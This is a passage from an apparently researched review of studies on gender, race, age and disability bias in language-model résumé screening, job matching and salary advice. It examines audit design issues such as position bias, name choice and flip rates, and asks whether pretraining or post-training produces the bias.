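The largest effect in Rozado's data came from the order in which candidates were listed. The models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models significantly preferred first place. The gap between first and second place was 27 percentage points, about twice the 13.8-point gap between women and men.

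Swapping the names separates these two effects. Each pair puts the woman first once and second once, so a model that always chose the first candidate would choose the woman half the time. Rozado's two averages also show how often models chose the woman in each order. Let *a* be the rate at which models chose the woman when she came first, and *b* the rate when she came second. Then (*a* + *b*)/2 = 0.569. When the woman came second, models chose the man, who was listed first, at a rate of 1 − *b*, so (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2 = 0.635. These equations give *a* = 0.704 and *b* = 0.434.

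| | Woman listed first | Man listed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models chose the woman | 70.4% | 43.4% | 56.9% |
| Models chose the first-listed candidate | 70.4% | 56.6% | 63.5% |

These models favour women, but an auditor who always listed the man first would have concluded that they favour men. Always listing the woman first would have made the preference for women look three times as large as it really is.

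Labels can make models appear to prefer one gender in the same way. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" for every man and "Candidate B" for every woman, the models chose A 52.3% of the time, even though they no longer had information about anyone's gender. The difference disappeared when Rozado alternated the labels between men and women.

Paired audits are especially prone to position bias. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that covers models used as judges, reports that the bias is strongest when the options are close in quality, and paired audits deliberately make them close. The bias can persist even when the options clearly differ in quality. In an audit of hiring for 14 jobs in India, Roy and colleagues had four models compare a stronger résumé with a weaker one. All four chose the stronger résumé more often when it came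 second. When it came first, two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose the weaker résumé more often than the stronger one. In lists of four, the strongest candidate did best when listed last.

That is the opposite of what Rozado found, so no single correction for position bias will work for every model. Retraining may not be enough either. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on lists of 15 candidates was still highly sensitive to where the matching résumé appeared. Results became stable only after a redesign of how the model processes position and relates each résumé to the job.

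### Ranking by similarity

The best-known evidence that language models prefer white men comes from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), which tested embedding models rather than models that give a verdict on a candidate. Software ranks the résumés by how close their embeddings are to that of the job description.

If a name shifts a résumé's embedding slightly away from the job description, the résumé drops in the ranking, even though no part of the system has judged the person. In Wilson and Caliskan's data, the cosine similarity of résumés from the right occupation was on average only 0.044 higher than that of résumés from the wrong one. Because the scores are so close, a tiny change can move a résumé past many others.

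Wilson and Caliskan used 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including chief executives and secondary school teachers. They headed each résumé with a first name typical of Black women, Black men, white women or white men, followed by the surname Williams, which Black and white Americans are about equally likely to have. For each job description, they kept the 10% of résumés that an embedding model rated closest to it, and tested whether the groups were equally represented. They did this with three embedding models across the nine occupations, which gave 27 tests for race and 27 for gender.

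In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) report that white names came out ahead in 85.1% of the tests. Men's names led in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%, with no significant difference in the rest. The gap was widest for Black men, who lost to white men in every test and came out ahead of Black women in only 14.8%.

These percentages are shares of tests, so they show how consistently the models favoured a group but not by how much. If a test includes 160 selected résumés, a split of 93 to 67 is enough to count as a significant preference, and in larger samples a proportionally smaller gap is enough. The 85.1% therefore can't be compared with a callback gap of two percentage points.

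Wilson and Caliskan also found that their results depended on their choice of names. To mirror the US population, they had picked white names that appear about 5.5 times as often in a large body of text as the Black men's names. A different way of matching names by frequency could change which race the models favoured in most tests. Some of the apparent preference for white names may therefore be a preference for common ones. The number of biased outcomes also rose by as much as 22.2% in shorter résumés, where the name makes up more of the text.

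The study is now mainly of historical interest. All three of its embedding models were built on Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, and later work on other embedding models has not found one consistent direction of bias. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral. With Cohere's model, white women were the most-selected group in 48% of cases and Black men in 4%. With Mistral's, white men were the most-selected group in 73% of cases and white women in 5%.

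Seshadri and colleagues also showed how much a count of significant tests depends on sample size. When they tested each job advertisement separately, 3.66% had a significantly uneven mix of groups among the top résumés, but the figure rose to 30.68% when they pooled the advertisements for each occupation. They attribute the increase mainly to the measure's sensitivity, since larger samples make small differences significant.

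In one study, changing the name on a résumé to one from another race or gender pushed it out of the top five nearly half the time (45.75%). But swapping one white woman's name for another's had a similar effect, as did other swaps within a group. With Mistral's model, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of the top-five résumés. Much of what looks like racial or gender bias in these systems may therefore be general instability. This instability still harms applicants, but a test that only compares names across groups will count some of it as prejudice.

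### What the form of the answer can reveal

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of the question changes the bias found. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, and fixed their main test before collecting any data. They sent 40,726 requests to five models from 2026, asking for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings of four people.

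The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. List order, race and gender all had small effects on the rankings. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.094 of a standard deviation, while the largest effect of race or gender was 0.049. The difference is within the margin of error, so order mattered at least roughly as much as race or gender.

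Tied rankings are hard to interpret. When four applications were identical except for names from four racial groups, the models ranked all four equal every time. But they also tied every set in which the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may reflect the otherwise identical text rather than fairness. The models may also have detected a test, because when asked what such a request was for, they described it as a check for fairness or bias 89% of the time.

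Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on disguised comparisons, in which the four candidates differed in quality. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. The models never ranked these candidates as tied. With extra data for hiring, the disguised rankings could rule out an average penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 of a place in the ranking.

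Vohra and Ravikiran found much weaker position bias than Rozado did. They allowed ties, gave the models candidates of differing quality and used newer models. Any of these could explain the difference, but neither study tested their effects separately.

Whether a model gives a score or a yes-or-no answer also affects how small a difference an audit can detect. Roy and colleagues started with résumés that met all of a job's requirements, then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed, and rose to 81.2 when three preferred ones were added. When it had to answer yes or no, it shortlisted every version every time. A yes-or-no audit would therefore have missed a 12-point drop caused by this candidate's name.

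Scores are more sensitive but harder to compare between models. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated a model's acceptances from its rejections ranged from 53 to 73 across models. A score of 65 would therefore usually mean acceptance by one model and rejection by another, and the same five-point gap can matter much more with one model than with another.

### Effects that averages hide

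Most audits compare group averages, which can miss large effects on individuals. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (*Bias in the Tails*, 2026) had four small or inexpensive models write nearly one million résumé summaries for a recruiter to read. They built 1,073 résumés from O*NET task descriptions, matched them with real job postings and gave each résumé eight names, covering four racial groups and two genders. Each summary had three factual sentences and one assessing the candidate's fit for the job.

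On average, the names had little effect on the summaries. The groups' summaries differed by less than one word in length and by at most about 0.01 in how positive they sounded, on a scale from −1 to 1. The factual sentences also stayed largely the same.

The differences appeared in the fourth sentence, in a minority of cases. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B assessed the same applicant for a chief executive's job under two names. The assessment under an Asian woman's name credited the applicant with "the ability to direct staff", while the one under a Black man's name referred to "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability". A classifier that rates how far a text presents someone as taking charge scored the first 0.08 and the second 0.90.

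To test whether such wording could change a decision, Nghiem and colleagues had two models score candidates' fit from 1 to 10. For each résumé, they counted how many of the eight versions reached a pass mark of 6. The flip rate is the share of the 28 possible pairs of names that get different decisions, which is *k*(8 − *k*)/28 if *k* versions pass. For example, if seven pass and one fails, the flip rate is 7/28, or 25%.

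When GPT-4o-mini judged full résumés, changing the candidate's name flipped an average of 5.6% of decisions, and some groups scored consistently higher than others. When it saw only the fourth sentence of summaries written by Gemma, a small Google model, the consistent group differences disappeared, but the flip rate rose to 8.8%. With Gemma as the judge, the flip rate rose from 2.9% to 10.2%. An audit of group averages would have rated the single-sentence setup as fairer, even though changing the name altered more decisions.

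Race and gender do not account for all of these flips. Nghiem and colleagues also ran each summary twice under the same name, changing only the random seed, a number that controls chance variation in the software. Of the cases where changing the name made an unusually large difference, 72% to 88% were also unstable when only the seed changed. Names mostly amplified differences in cases that were already unstable. Demographic signals still seem to have some effect, because pairs of names from different races generally produced large differences more often than pairs from the same race.

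### Neutral because it can't tell candidates apart

A model that gave every applicant the same score would pass any test of equal treatment or equal selection rates, and would be useless. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, found a case close to this among 13 versions of eight consumer chatbots. The fast version of Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave a finance résumé the same average score under every group of names as it did with the name removed, and did the same for a human resources résumé. (It did mark down an underqualified candidate's résumé by up to 4.8 points when a name was present.)

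Webster then gave the chatbots résumés that didn't match the job. For a human resources post, Grok scored the human resources résumé 92, a banking call-centre manager's 92 and the finance résumé 89. ChatGPT's fast version gave them 83, 61 and 24. Webster also wrote a résumé for a service worker with no finance experience and scattered finance terms through it, such as a mention of overheard conversations about working capital. Grok gave it 92 for a finance director's job, compared with 15 for an irrelevant résumé without the terms. Grok was evidently responding to vocabulary, so its even treatment of names is weak evidence that it would judge real candidates fairly.

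Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, measured competence and neutrality separately. They used real job advertisements to generate pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's qualifications plus one to three more relevant ones, and was therefore the right choice. They also made pairs with equal qualifications but different signals of race or gender, where the right answer was to decline to choose. The table shows results for software engineering jobs.

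| Model | Chose the better candidate | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |

Llama 3.3 70B looks neutral in the last column, but it also chose neither candidate in 26% of the pairs where one was plainly better, so some of its neutrality is a general tendency not to choose. Gemma 3 12B is good at identifying the better candidate, but it usually picks someone even when there is no reason to prefer either, so names can influence the result.

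These tests are easier than real hiring, where one candidate rarely has all of another's qualifications and more. Accuracy also fell by about 9 percentage points on average when Castleman and colleagues used real résumés. When the models had to choose a candidate, many chose white men least often, while GPT-5 chose all groups at nearly equal rates. An audit's results can therefore depend on whether it lets a model answer "neither."

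### What a sound audit needs

An audit must hold everything fixed except the signal of identity, which even careful researchers can fail to do. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, applications with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. They traced this to their schedule for assigning names, which had put Black names on weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications had averaged 2.96, while the ones with white names had averaged 3.39. When they compared the same applications under both sets of names, the effect shrank to 0.01 points. The safest design puts every name on every résumé. The model version, settings and prompt should also stay fixed and match what the employer uses, including whether the model may declare a tie.

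Studies should randomise or balance whatever they can't hold fixed. Candidates should appear in every position equally often, and labels such as A and B should rotate. Each group needs many names, matched for how common they are, so that the result for a whole race doesn't depend on one unusual name. If language models write the résumés, studies should use more than one. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tests whether models prefer their own writing, and Castleman and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy differed by up to 16 percentage points depending on which model had written the résumés.

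The report should give the size of each gap with its margin of error, and the selection rates at the employer's own cut-off, because a count of significant tests shows neither. It should give separate results for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. It should also compare how often a name from a different group changes an individual decision with how often a rerun or another name from the same group does, because readers need that comparison to tell discrimination from noise.

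A finding of no bias needs evidence that the model can tell good candidates from bad ones and that the audit would have detected a bias if there had been one. Vohra and Ravikiran tested the second point by planting artificial disparities in their triage rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero, so the same test could have missed a real disparity of that size.

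## Do models suggest different jobs and pay to different groups?

In most published tests, models suggest different jobs and pay to different groups. They tend to advise women to ask for less money than otherwise identical men, and to match women with caring and clerical work. These results are compatible with the screening audits, in which most models rate women slightly above men, because a model can favour women when it assesses candidates for a given job and still steer them towards other work or lower pay. Results by race and ethnicity are less consistent.

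### Early studies

Salinas, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA to suggest jobs and salaries for a friend who had just been laid off in the United States. The prompts called the friend "he" or "she", and most named one of 19 countries that the friend might have to return to. Both models suggested assistant and administrative jobs more often to women, and trades such as plumbing and welding more often to men. With two of the three prompt wordings, ChatGPT was over 20 percentage points more likely to suggest driving, warehouse or labouring work to men. LLaMA's largest gap between men and women for any type of job was under 10 points.

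Nationality affected ChatGPT's salary suggestions more than gender did. The median was about $30,000 for Mexicans and at least $85,000 for people from every other country. But when the prompt named no country, the medians were also low, at $33,000 for men and $45,000 for women. ChatGPT may have associated a possible return to Germany or India with skilled workers on visas, but not a possible return to Mexico.

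Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, used only first names to signal race and gender. They gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B lists of eight names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and asked whom to hire. They told the models that all eight candidates had similar education and experience. White women were the most-chosen group in 28 of 40 occupations with GPT-3.5 and in 26 with Llama 3.

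The models then recommended a salary for one candidate at a time, based on a name and a biography without gendered words. White women did worse in this test. GPT-3.5 offered them significantly less than white men in 19 of 28 occupations and more in none, while Llama 3 offered them less in 16 and more in three. Although Black men were the most-chosen group in only one or two of the 40 occupations, both models offered them more than white men in 16 of the 28. The pay gaps were small, averaging 0.7% for GPT-3.5 and 1.2% for Llama 3 where men's and women's offers differed significantly.

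### Which sex suits the job?

The largest study of whether models steer groups toward different occupations is *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025). It used 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job portal and six small, freely downloadable models. For each advertisement, a model was asked to choose whether "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", two equally qualified candidates, should get an interview. The prompt gave no other information about the candidates, so they differed only in sex. Declining to choose would have been the fair answer, but Llama 3.1 declined for only about 6% of advertisements and the other models for 1.5% or less.

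No employer screens applicants this way. The experiment measures which sex a model associates with a job, and it can't show how the model would treat two real applications.

The overall share of women chosen is a poor summary of the results, partly because of position bias. Ministral chose the woman for 1.4% of advertisements, but for 99.9% when Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi reversed the order of "Mr." and "Ms." in the prompt. Averaged over both orders, Gemma, Llama 3 and Granite favoured women, Qwen and Llama 3.1 favoured men, and Ministral favoured neither. These averages do not support the claim in Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's summary that most of the models favour men.

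Llama 3.1's answers are the easiest to interpret because it chose women for 41% of advertisements whether the woman or the man was listed first. It chose the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs. Across broad occupational groups, its choices correlated strongly (0.84) with how often employers had explicitly asked for a woman. Only about 2% of advertisements stated a preference, and the pattern remained when these were excluded, so explicit requests alone do not explain it.

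Mentioning career counselling in an advertisement raised Llama 3.1's probability of choosing the woman by 7.6 percentage points, while mentioning web development, accounting or several other skills lowered it. The model also associated remote work and flexible schedules with women, and travel and night shifts with men.

A model can choose women exactly half the time and still sort the sexes into different work. In this invented example, a model chooses a man or a woman for each of 400 advertisements:

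| Occupation | Salary | Women chosen | Men chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care assistant | $30,000 | 80 | 20 |
| Receptionist | $40,000 | 70 | 30 |
| Electrician | $50,000 | 30 | 70 |
| Software developer | $80,000 | 20 | 80 |
| All | | 200 | 200 |

The jobs for which the model chose women pay $41,500 on average and those for which it chose men pay $58,500, even though each occupation pays both sexes the same. An auditor who looked only at the bottom row, which shows perfect equality, would miss this gap.

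Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi measured this kind of sorting with the index of dissimilarity, a standard measure of segregation. The index compares each occupation's share of all the jobs for which the model chose women with its share of all the jobs for which it chose men. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. For care assistants, the shares are 80/200 and 20/200, a difference of 0.3. The other differences are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so the index is 0.5, which means that half of the women's jobs would have to move to another occupation to match the men's distribution. The index ranges from 0, when there is no segregation, to 1, when the sexes share no occupations.

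The six models chose women at very different rates, so Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also compared them at a common rate. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and they adjusted how high the probability of "Ms. X" had to be to count as a choice until every model chose women for half of the advertisements. The last two columns of the table use these adjusted choices. The pay differences are converted from the paper's logarithmic units.

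| Model | Women chosen | Women chosen, order reversed | Index of dissimilarity at 50% women | Pay in women's jobs relative to men's at 50% women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 0.33 | −57% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 0.21 | −13% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 0.25 | −9% |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% | 0.21 | −9% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 0.32 | +16% |
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% | 0.38 | −48% |

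All six models segregated men and women into different jobs, and five matched women with lower-paid ones. The exception, Llama 3, segregated more than most but matched women with better-paid jobs, so segregation does not always mean lower-paid jobs for women.

The pay figures are less reliable than the segregation figures. Only 36% of the advertisements stated a salary, and the adjustment can greatly change the result. Before adjustment, Ministral chose women for jobs that paid about 22% more, but it chose very few women, mostly for jobs where the employer had asked for a woman. Its answers also depended almost entirely on presentation order, so its 57% figure deserves little weight.

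In Llama 3.1's unadjusted answers, the jobs for which it chose women paid about 3% less than those for which it chose men, based on the advertisements used for this comparison. The gap disappeared when Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi compared jobs in the same occupation and state, with similar requirements and hours. It therefore came from the model matching women with lower-paid kinds of work, rather than with lower-paid openings within each kind.

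Whether a model steers men and women toward different occupations also depends on its instructions. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model wrote career essays about male and female subjects. With a neutral prompt, it gave stereotypically male occupations to 67.5% of subjects of each gender. With a deliberately biased prompt, it gave stereotypically female occupations to 93.5% of the women. A company that builds a careers chatbot on a fairly neutral model could therefore introduce steering through the instructions it writes.

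### What salary to ask for

The best evidence on recent models comes from *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), which tested advice on negotiating a job offer. The first of its two experiments used 6,000 open-ended requests, modelled on what professionals had typed into an AI negotiation coach. The fictitious users were marketing managers, IT managers or management consultants, aged 35 or 45, and each stated their gender. On average, men received salary targets $2,408 higher than women did (95% interval $2,097 to $2,720). The gap favoured men in all six combinations of job and age.

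In their second, preregistered experiment, Born and colleagues used first names and pronouns to signal gender and sent 20,000 queries to each of four models. All four recommended higher targets for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594. The average gap was $5,820, but Born and colleagues warn that this figure depends heavily on how one weights the models. The gaps were larger than in the first experiment, but this doesn't show that a name has more influence than a stated gender, because the two experiments used different prompts.

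All four models also gave men a wider range to negotiate within. Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised ranges that spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women.

A difference in starting pay can grow, because later raises are usually percentages of current pay. If a gap of $2,408 carried over fully into salaries and both people then received 3% raises each year, the woman would earn about $27,600 less over ten years. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since employers don't simply pay what a candidate asks. Born and colleagues did not test whether users follow the advice, but they cite decades of research showing that people's expectations before a negotiation affect its outcome.

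The models also recommended different terms of employment to women and men. In the first experiment, advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of the mentions of parental leave. Advice to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of the mentions of stock options or other equity. Standard items such as health and retirement benefits came up about equally often for both.

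In the second experiment, the models ranked 25 terms by priority. The odds of a higher ranking for remote or hybrid work were 2.3 times as high for women as for men, and the ratio for parental leave was nearly as large. Equity, relocation assistance, severance pay and salary increases ranked higher for men. Wellness programmes were the only term with no significant difference. Born and colleagues then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with the traditional role of breadwinner or caregiver. The more strongly people associated a term with breadwinning, the more the models prioritised it for men (the correlation had an absolute value of 0.71).

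One defence of the models is that they predict what users want. If women on average value flexibility more than men do, advice that puts it first will suit more women than advice that doesn't. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to a woman who has said nothing about her preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the average is right. They add that workplaces partly shape those preferences.

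The defence is partly persuasive for parental leave and flexible hours, though a model could ask the user about them. It is much weaker for the salary target. A woman who wants flexible hours may choose to accept lower pay in exchange, but that does not justify suggesting a lower target to a woman who has not said she wants them.

These results come from American professional jobs and names typical of white people, so they provide no evidence about race. Other studies provide some, but they tested older models.

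### Ethnicity, stated or inferred

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, what salary a user should request. Each question followed a short sentence stating the user's sex, ethnicity or migrant status. The jobs were junior and senior posts in Denver in five fields, including law, medicine and engineering, and each model answered each question 30 times. They compared men with women, each pair of four ethnic groups, and expatriates, migrants and refugees with one another. Of the 400 comparisons, 111 (27.8%) showed a significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold.

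When the recommended pay differed, the models often suggested less for women than for men, and less for Black and Hispanic users than for white users. They tended to suggest higher pay for expatriates and lower pay for refugees. The 27.8% figure combines all these comparisons, so it doesn't show how much of the difference was between ethnic groups.

Sorokovikova and colleagues then combined the identities with the highest average recommendations into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" received significantly higher recommendations than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. Because they chose the extremes, the result mainly shows that disadvantages can add up. Few people would describe themselves this way when asking about pay, but an assistant with a memory may have learned the same facts from earlier conversations.

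Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether earlier conversations have this effect. They used 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose gender and ethnicity were recorded. To the end of each conversation they added the same question, which described a job and the user's qualifications and asked for a starting salary. If the user's identity had no influence on the model's answer, the salary should not have varied with the earlier conversation.

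Both models tested, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, recommended lower salaries to non-white users than to white users. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. The largest average difference was just over $400, far smaller than most of the gender gaps that Born and colleagues found.

These conversations are more realistic than a one-line label, but they are harder to interpret. People of different groups may have discussed different topics, and some may have stated their identity outright, which Kearney and colleagues did not check. The vast majority of the Black participants were from Africa, so the results may not apply to Black Americans. The results are evidence that a model's salary advice can vary with a user's earlier conversation, but weaker evidence that accent or style in the text causes the difference.

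Llama 3 70B was also tested in Nghiem and colleagues' study of first names, where it usually suggested lower pay for women. The two studies used different signals of identity, and the model advised an employer in one and a job seeker in the other. The signal alone can change the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels on questions about salary, health and law. According to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), different signals of the same group changed the models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped, so both the size and direction of the measured bias depended on the signal. A company that tests its careers assistant only with names could miss a bias that appears when users state their ethnicity.

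### Likelier to be hired, offered less

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models 120 real résumés from 24 fields, each under many names. They asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. The models answered each question without seeing their other answers. Overall, they were 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, and they usually rated women as better qualified. But five of the seven, all except GPT-4 and Gemini, offered women less pay on average.

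Both effects are weaker than this contrast suggests. With the plain prompt and typical men's and women's names, only two of six models showed a statistically significant difference in hiring. The overall pay gap was under three cents on the dollar. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the study is better evidence that the two patterns can occur together than that they occur together in current products.

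Other models also favoured women in some respects and disadvantaged them in others. In the Indian study, Gemma chose women for 87% of advertisements, but those jobs paid about 20% less than the ones for which it chose men. The models that Sorokovikova and colleagues tested recommended lower salaries to women in many cases. But when marking answers to test questions, some of them were more likely to accept an answer from a woman than the same answer from a man, even when it was wrong. The models Rozado tested favoured women overall, but most strongly in jobs already held mostly by women.

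A model can favor women within any given job, for instance by adding a small bonus to every woman's score. The same model can still rate a woman as a better fit for care work than for construction, and suggest a lower salary for her. The studies show that these responses coexist, but none tested why.

Post-training may have corrected the more recognisable kind of discrimination. Developers know that a model might reject women, and can train it not to. Bias in a salary figure or a list of benefits is harder to notice, because it appears only when someone compares the answer with the one given to a man. Nghiem and colleagues suspect that post-training explains the split between hiring and pay, and Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate when a question seems to risk a biased answer. An experiment described in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) fits this idea.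 GPT-4 rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people, but still preferred men's names when choosing someone to lead a management workshop.

Another possibility is that models treat a hiring question as a judgement and a pay question as a prediction. When asked what a woman should earn, a model may estimate what women in that job actually earn, and so reproduce the existing pay gap. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that copied the American labour market would offer Black men less than white men, and in the study by Nghiem and colleagues both models more often offered Black men more.

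Born and colleagues say that their experiments cannot show whether the pay gap comes from the original training text, post-training or the settings used to generate answers. Researchers could test this directly by asking a base model and its post-trained version the same screening and pay questions. If post-training explains the split between screening and pay, the base model should disadvantage women on both questions, and the post-trained version only on pay.

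## Does the bias come from training text or from later training?

Both stages contribute, but they seem to do so in different ways. Training text gives a model associations between groups and kinds of work. Post-training makes the model respond much more to what a résumé says, including any statement of the candidate's gender or race. In several tests, it also shifts choices towards women. The strongest evidence comes from two 2026 studies that gave base models and their post-trained versions the same hiring task.

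### What models learn from text

Online images and text both portray women as younger than men. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. The women shown were consistently younger than the men, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI base model from 2019 that learned from online text, the more strongly a social category was associated with men, the older the age associated with it tended to be (a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 categories).

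Guilbeault and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using men's and women's names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.92 years less relevant experience. A woman who gives a chatbot only her name and target job may therefore get a draft that lists less experience than a man's would.

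The same model scored the résumés from 1 to 100. It gave older applicants higher scores, and each extra year of age raised a man's score by 0.04 points more than a woman's, or 0.8 points over 20 years. Older men scored highest, but young women scored above young men.

GPT-4o mini had already been through post-training, so this experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages. That is easier with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes the training text as well as the models. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) searched that text for 220 occupations and found that only 28 appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Women made up a smaller share in the text than in the real workforce, and a slightly smaller share still in the base model's output. Post-trained versions mentioned women more often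 but still associated them with stereotypical jobs. Part of the increase may come from the prompts, since the base model completed sentences while the post-trained versions answered questions.

### The same models before and after post-training

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation they generated 100 candidates, drawing skills, education and experience from distributions in O*NET. They made eight copies of each résumé and added a block of text to each copy stating a different combination of gender, race (Black or white) and disability status. Each model then made 70,800 choices, each between two different candidates.

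Because the candidates' qualifications were known numbers, Wang and colleagues could estimate how much each qualification and each identity counted. They report identity effects as a log discrimination ratio. This is the natural logarithm of one candidate's chance of selection divided by the other's, when the two differ only in that identity. Zero means equal chances, and raising *e* to the power of the number turns it back into an ordinary ratio. For the 20 post-trained models:

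- Women: *e*^0.119 = 1.13, or 13% more selections than identical men.
- Black candidates: *e*^0.079 = 1.08, or 8% more than identical white candidates.
- Disabled candidates: *e*^−0.066 = 0.94, or 6% fewer than identical non-disabled candidates.

A ratio of 1.13 means that a woman is chosen over an otherwise identical man about 53% of the time. That is a smaller preference than the 57% Rozado found with names.

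Across ten matched pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training raised the advantage of women by 396% and that of Black candidates by 413%, and worsened the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the base models chose almost at random. Post-training also raised the weight the models gave every qualification, by 235% to 352%.

A model that answers more consistently will show larger effects for every factor, including identity and merit. The last two columns of this table therefore divide each identity effect by the effect of a year's work experience, using Wang and colleagues' published coefficients.

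| Candidate | Log ratio, base | Log ratio, post-trained | Worth in months of experience, base | Worth in months of experience, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | +3.3 | +3.8 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −4.4 | −2.6 |

Relative to the effect of experience, the advantages for women and Black candidates barely grew after post-training, and the disability penalty shrank. The absolute effects still matter to applicants because they determine how often identity decides between two equal candidates. But "amplifies" suggests that post-training made identity far more important relative to merit, and these numbers don't support that.

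The other study used names, as most audits do. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten models choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations that usually require a degree. On average, post-training raised the callback rate of Black applicants by 1.5 percentage points relative to white applicants, and that of women by 1.1 points relative to men. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 disadvantaged Black names by about 7 points, and post-training removed that gap. Without these two models, there was no significant racial shift.

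Both studies tested Olmo 3. Bone and colleagues found that its post-training left a small advantage for women's names unchanged and eliminated one for Black names. Post-training may therefore help women and Black candidates more when a résumé states their identity than when it has to be inferred from a name.

Post-training changed age bias more consistently. Bone and colleagues indicated age by graduation year, and in eight of the ten models post-training reduced the chances of applicants over 45 compared with those under 35. The average shift was 3.6 points. In Olmo 3, the penalty for older applicants doubled from 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model to imitate example answers. GPT-4o mini's higher scores for older applicants don't contradict this, because the older applicants it generated also had longer careers.

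### A general shift on top of old stereotypes

Post-training seems to raise women's chances across occupations without changing which occupations a model associates with women. The base models that Wang and colleagues tested slightly preferred women, mainly in jobs where women are common. Women's log ratio was about zero in the most male occupations and 0.05 in the most female ones. Post-training raised it by roughly 0.1 across occupations, and by rather more in well-paid jobs, but did not significantly change how steeply it rose from male to female occupations.

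In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found much the same in a different task. They asked OLMo 3, at four points in its training, to write about people in 15 occupations without giving their gender. Supervised fine-tuning multiplied the odds that the model made the person a woman by 2.31. By the end of post-training, the odds were 3.14 times those of the base model, but the occupational stereotypes remained. If the base model had written about women half the time, the final model would do so 76% of the time. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scored the expertise models displayed when prompts named a group and an occupation. Here too, post-training raised the scores but left the order of the groups largely unchanged.

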